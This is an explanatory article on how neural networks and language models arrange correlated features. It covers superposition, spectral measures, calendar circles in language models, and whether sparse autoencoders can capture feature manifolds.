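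Word frequency also affects how wide the layer can get before such structure fades. The months became nearly perpendicular at a width where the rarer Roman numerals were still arranged in order. A word can have an orderly position even when the network represents it poorly. Words whose readings explained less than 30% of their variance still formed sensible clusters, because the network had placed them along directions they shared with related words.

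### Two reasons to share a subspace

In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov and colleagues distinguish incidental from structural interference. Incidental interference occurs when a network reuses dimensions for unrelated features that rarely occur together, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra". It is a side effect of compression that someone interpreting the network would like to undo. Structural interference occurs when features share a subspace because they are related, as the days of the week are. Removing this interference would destroy information about the relationship.

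One illustration has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along a line perpendicular to it. Listing the five directions separately leaves out these two groups. The Gram matrix includes them, but they are hard to see in a table of thousands of features in arbitrary order.

The matrix $F = WW^\top$ from their theorem about perpendicular blocks doesn't depend on the order of the features. In the example, its eigenspaces (the subspaces that it stretches uniformly) are the plane and the line. Ivanov and colleagues calculate what fraction of each feature's squared length lies in each eigenspace, and call these fractions the feature's spectral measure. "Rock" lies entirely in the plane. A feature divided between several eigenspaces belongs to several groups.

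This can reveal a connection between two features that isn't visible from their overlap alone. For example, four features could have directions in a plane at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees. The first and third have zero overlap, so they would look unrelated in a pairwise comparison, but they lie in the same eigenspace and both overlap with the other two features.

The eigenspaces contain no information beyond the overlaps, though, since the full Gram matrix determines the arrangement up to rotation. They can also group too many features together. If a second coin had its own line, perpendicular to the first coin's, both coins would fall into the same eigenspace, because F would stretch both lines equally.

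A bigger difficulty is that the geometry doesn't show why features share a subspace. If "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" shared a line, they would have the same spectral measure as "heads" and "tails" sharing one. To tell incidental sharing from structural sharing, a researcher also has to know how the features occur in the data or what the network does with them. Ivanov and colleagues verified the conditions for recovering the full geometry only in toy models.

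### Circles in language models

The days of the week are the standard example of structure in a real network. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave language models simple calendar problems, such as which day comes two days after Monday. In Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days lay on a circle in calendar order, as did those for the months. In many layers, this circle appeared in the two directions along which the activations varied most.

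One explanation is that the models need a circle to calculate. Small networks that learn modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder) represent numbers by sines and cosines. Prieto and colleagues trained such a network on addition modulo 113, using each pair of numbers only once so that no correlations in the data could produce the circle. Accuracy was still 94% when they kept only the sine and cosine directions of the number vectors, but fell to 3% when they removed those directions. They call such directions value-coding because position along them gives a quantity, whereas a presence-coding feature only indicates that something is there.

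GPT-2 also has the calendar circles, however, and it fails at the sums. It therefore seems to have acquired the circles for some other reason. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive them from word counts. Word embedding models learn vectors whose inner products approximate a table of associations, which record how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict. For months, the association depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Every row of the table is then a shifted copy of the first, and the eigenvectors of such a table are sines and cosines. The pair with one cycle per year has the largest eigenvalue and gives the circle. Pairs with n cycles add smaller ripples. If the association decays exponentially with distance, their squared size is proportional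 to

$$\frac{1}{1 + \pi^2 n^2 \sigma^2} ,$$

where σ is the decay length in half-years. At σ = 1, the ripple with two cycles has about a quarter of the squared size of the circle. Prieto and colleagues also saw their months undulate in a third dimension.

Karkada and colleagues then removed every sentence that mentioned two months, and the circle remained at moderate embedding dimensions. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the season. The embeddings of "January" and "February" can end up close together because both words occur near words for snow, even if they never appear in the same sentence. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to other symmetries and uses it to explain a spherical arrangement of celestial objects in language models.

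This theory assumes the model has enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table. Training still makes the overlap between features match their association, because that is the model's objective. The toy model's objective is instead to recover each feature separately, so overlap is useful only when dimensions are scarce.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether the points between two days on the circle of activations also have a meaning, such as a time of day. It fitted a closed curve through the average activations for the seven days. Earlier and later hours shifted the activations towards the neighbouring day, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while adjacent days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

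They then changed the activations directly, using sentences that ended just before an hour, such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day along the curve changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while a change of the same length along a direction outside the plane of the circle moved it by one to two hours. As prompts became less certain between two days, activations moved towards the centre along one day's spoke and didn't fill the gaps between days.

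The model's later layers also responded to the days as separate states. When Gupta and colleagues moved an early activation around the curve at a steady speed, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They are cautious about this result because researchers don't fully understand why some regions of activation space are less sensitive than others. Weekdays are also discrete, so colours or other continuous quantities could behave differently. For weekdays, the findings fit seven presence-coding features arranged in a circle better than a continuous value.

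### Noise to remove or structure to keep

The case for treating overlap as noise is stronger than the circles may suggest. The 2022 networks gave correlated features perpendicular directions when they could, and the word networks lost their structure as they got wider. Most of the words that could be recovered from the word networks needed a non-linear readout. A reading that depends on context is also partly a guess, so a passage that mentions Christmas in an unusual setting gets a low reading, even though the word is most informative there. On this view, helpful overlap is a second-best solution for a network that lacks the capacity to store the feature properly.

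Correlations in the data predict that related features form clusters and that months are arranged in calendar order, which minimising overlap does not. A network with limited space has to make some errors, and it can make the average error smaller by relying on which features usually occur together. In word embeddings, training has to get the overlaps right, so treating them as noise would discard most of what the model has learned.

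The two views disagree about results that researchers can measure:

| Measurement | If overlap is only noise | If overlap records structure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angle between features that often occur together | Wide | Narrow | Perpendicular in toy models with room, narrow under tight compression or weight decay |
| Reading of a feature alone and in its usual context | Better alone | Better in context | Better in context for "Christmas" and "Beatles" in 81% of passages |
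| Effect of more dimensions | Overlap disappears | Overlap remains | Disappears in autoencoders, remains in the theory of word embeddings |

The evidence favours the second view of where directions lie when features are correlated and dimensions are scarce. The first view still describes how most features are read out, because the network has to filter out any interference that the correlations don't make useful. Shi and colleagues also conclude that the outcome depends on the feature distribution and the training objective, not just on correlation. Prieto and colleagues don't yet have a complete theory of when each mechanism dominates.

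The evidence is less settled for language models. The circles and clusters fit the second view, but the most direct test, which compares a feature alone with the same feature in context, used autoencoders trained on word lists. Language models also predict text instead of reconstructing features, which may make them more like word embeddings and preserve overlap even where there is room to spread features apart.

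### Searching for separate directions

Sparse autoencoders look for separate directions, which suits features with incidental overlap better than features with a shared structure. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that correlated features can form a circle even when each has a single direction, so a circle alone is no reason to abandon sparse autoencoders. The paper's word lists could serve as a benchmark for whether an autoencoder recovers the true overlaps as well as the directions.

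Single directions are a poor fit for continuous curves. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on points from a circle can slightly reduce their loss by covering it with more and more latents, each active on a short arc. In a real network, those latents might replace latents for rarer features. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) mixed 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, and found that autoencoders captured the shapes' subspaces best at an intermediate number of active latents. Even outside that range, they could recover the shapes from the latents afterwards. The block-sparse methods in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) instead look for small groups of directions from the start.

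To interpret a group of features, Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether its arrangement matches how often the features occur together. If it does, the data probably produced the arrangement. If the inputs are uncorrelated, the network more likely learned it for a calculation. The weekday experiments also check whether any natural input lands in the gaps in the arrangement, and whether moving an activation into a gap changes the output as it should if the group represents the supposed quantity.

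Overlap between correlated features also makes a network harder to edit. If the "Christmas" and "December" directions overlap, removing the component along "Christmas" also weakens "December". Making the two directions perpendicular first would prevent this, but a network that relied on December to recognise Christmas would then recognise Christmas less accurately.
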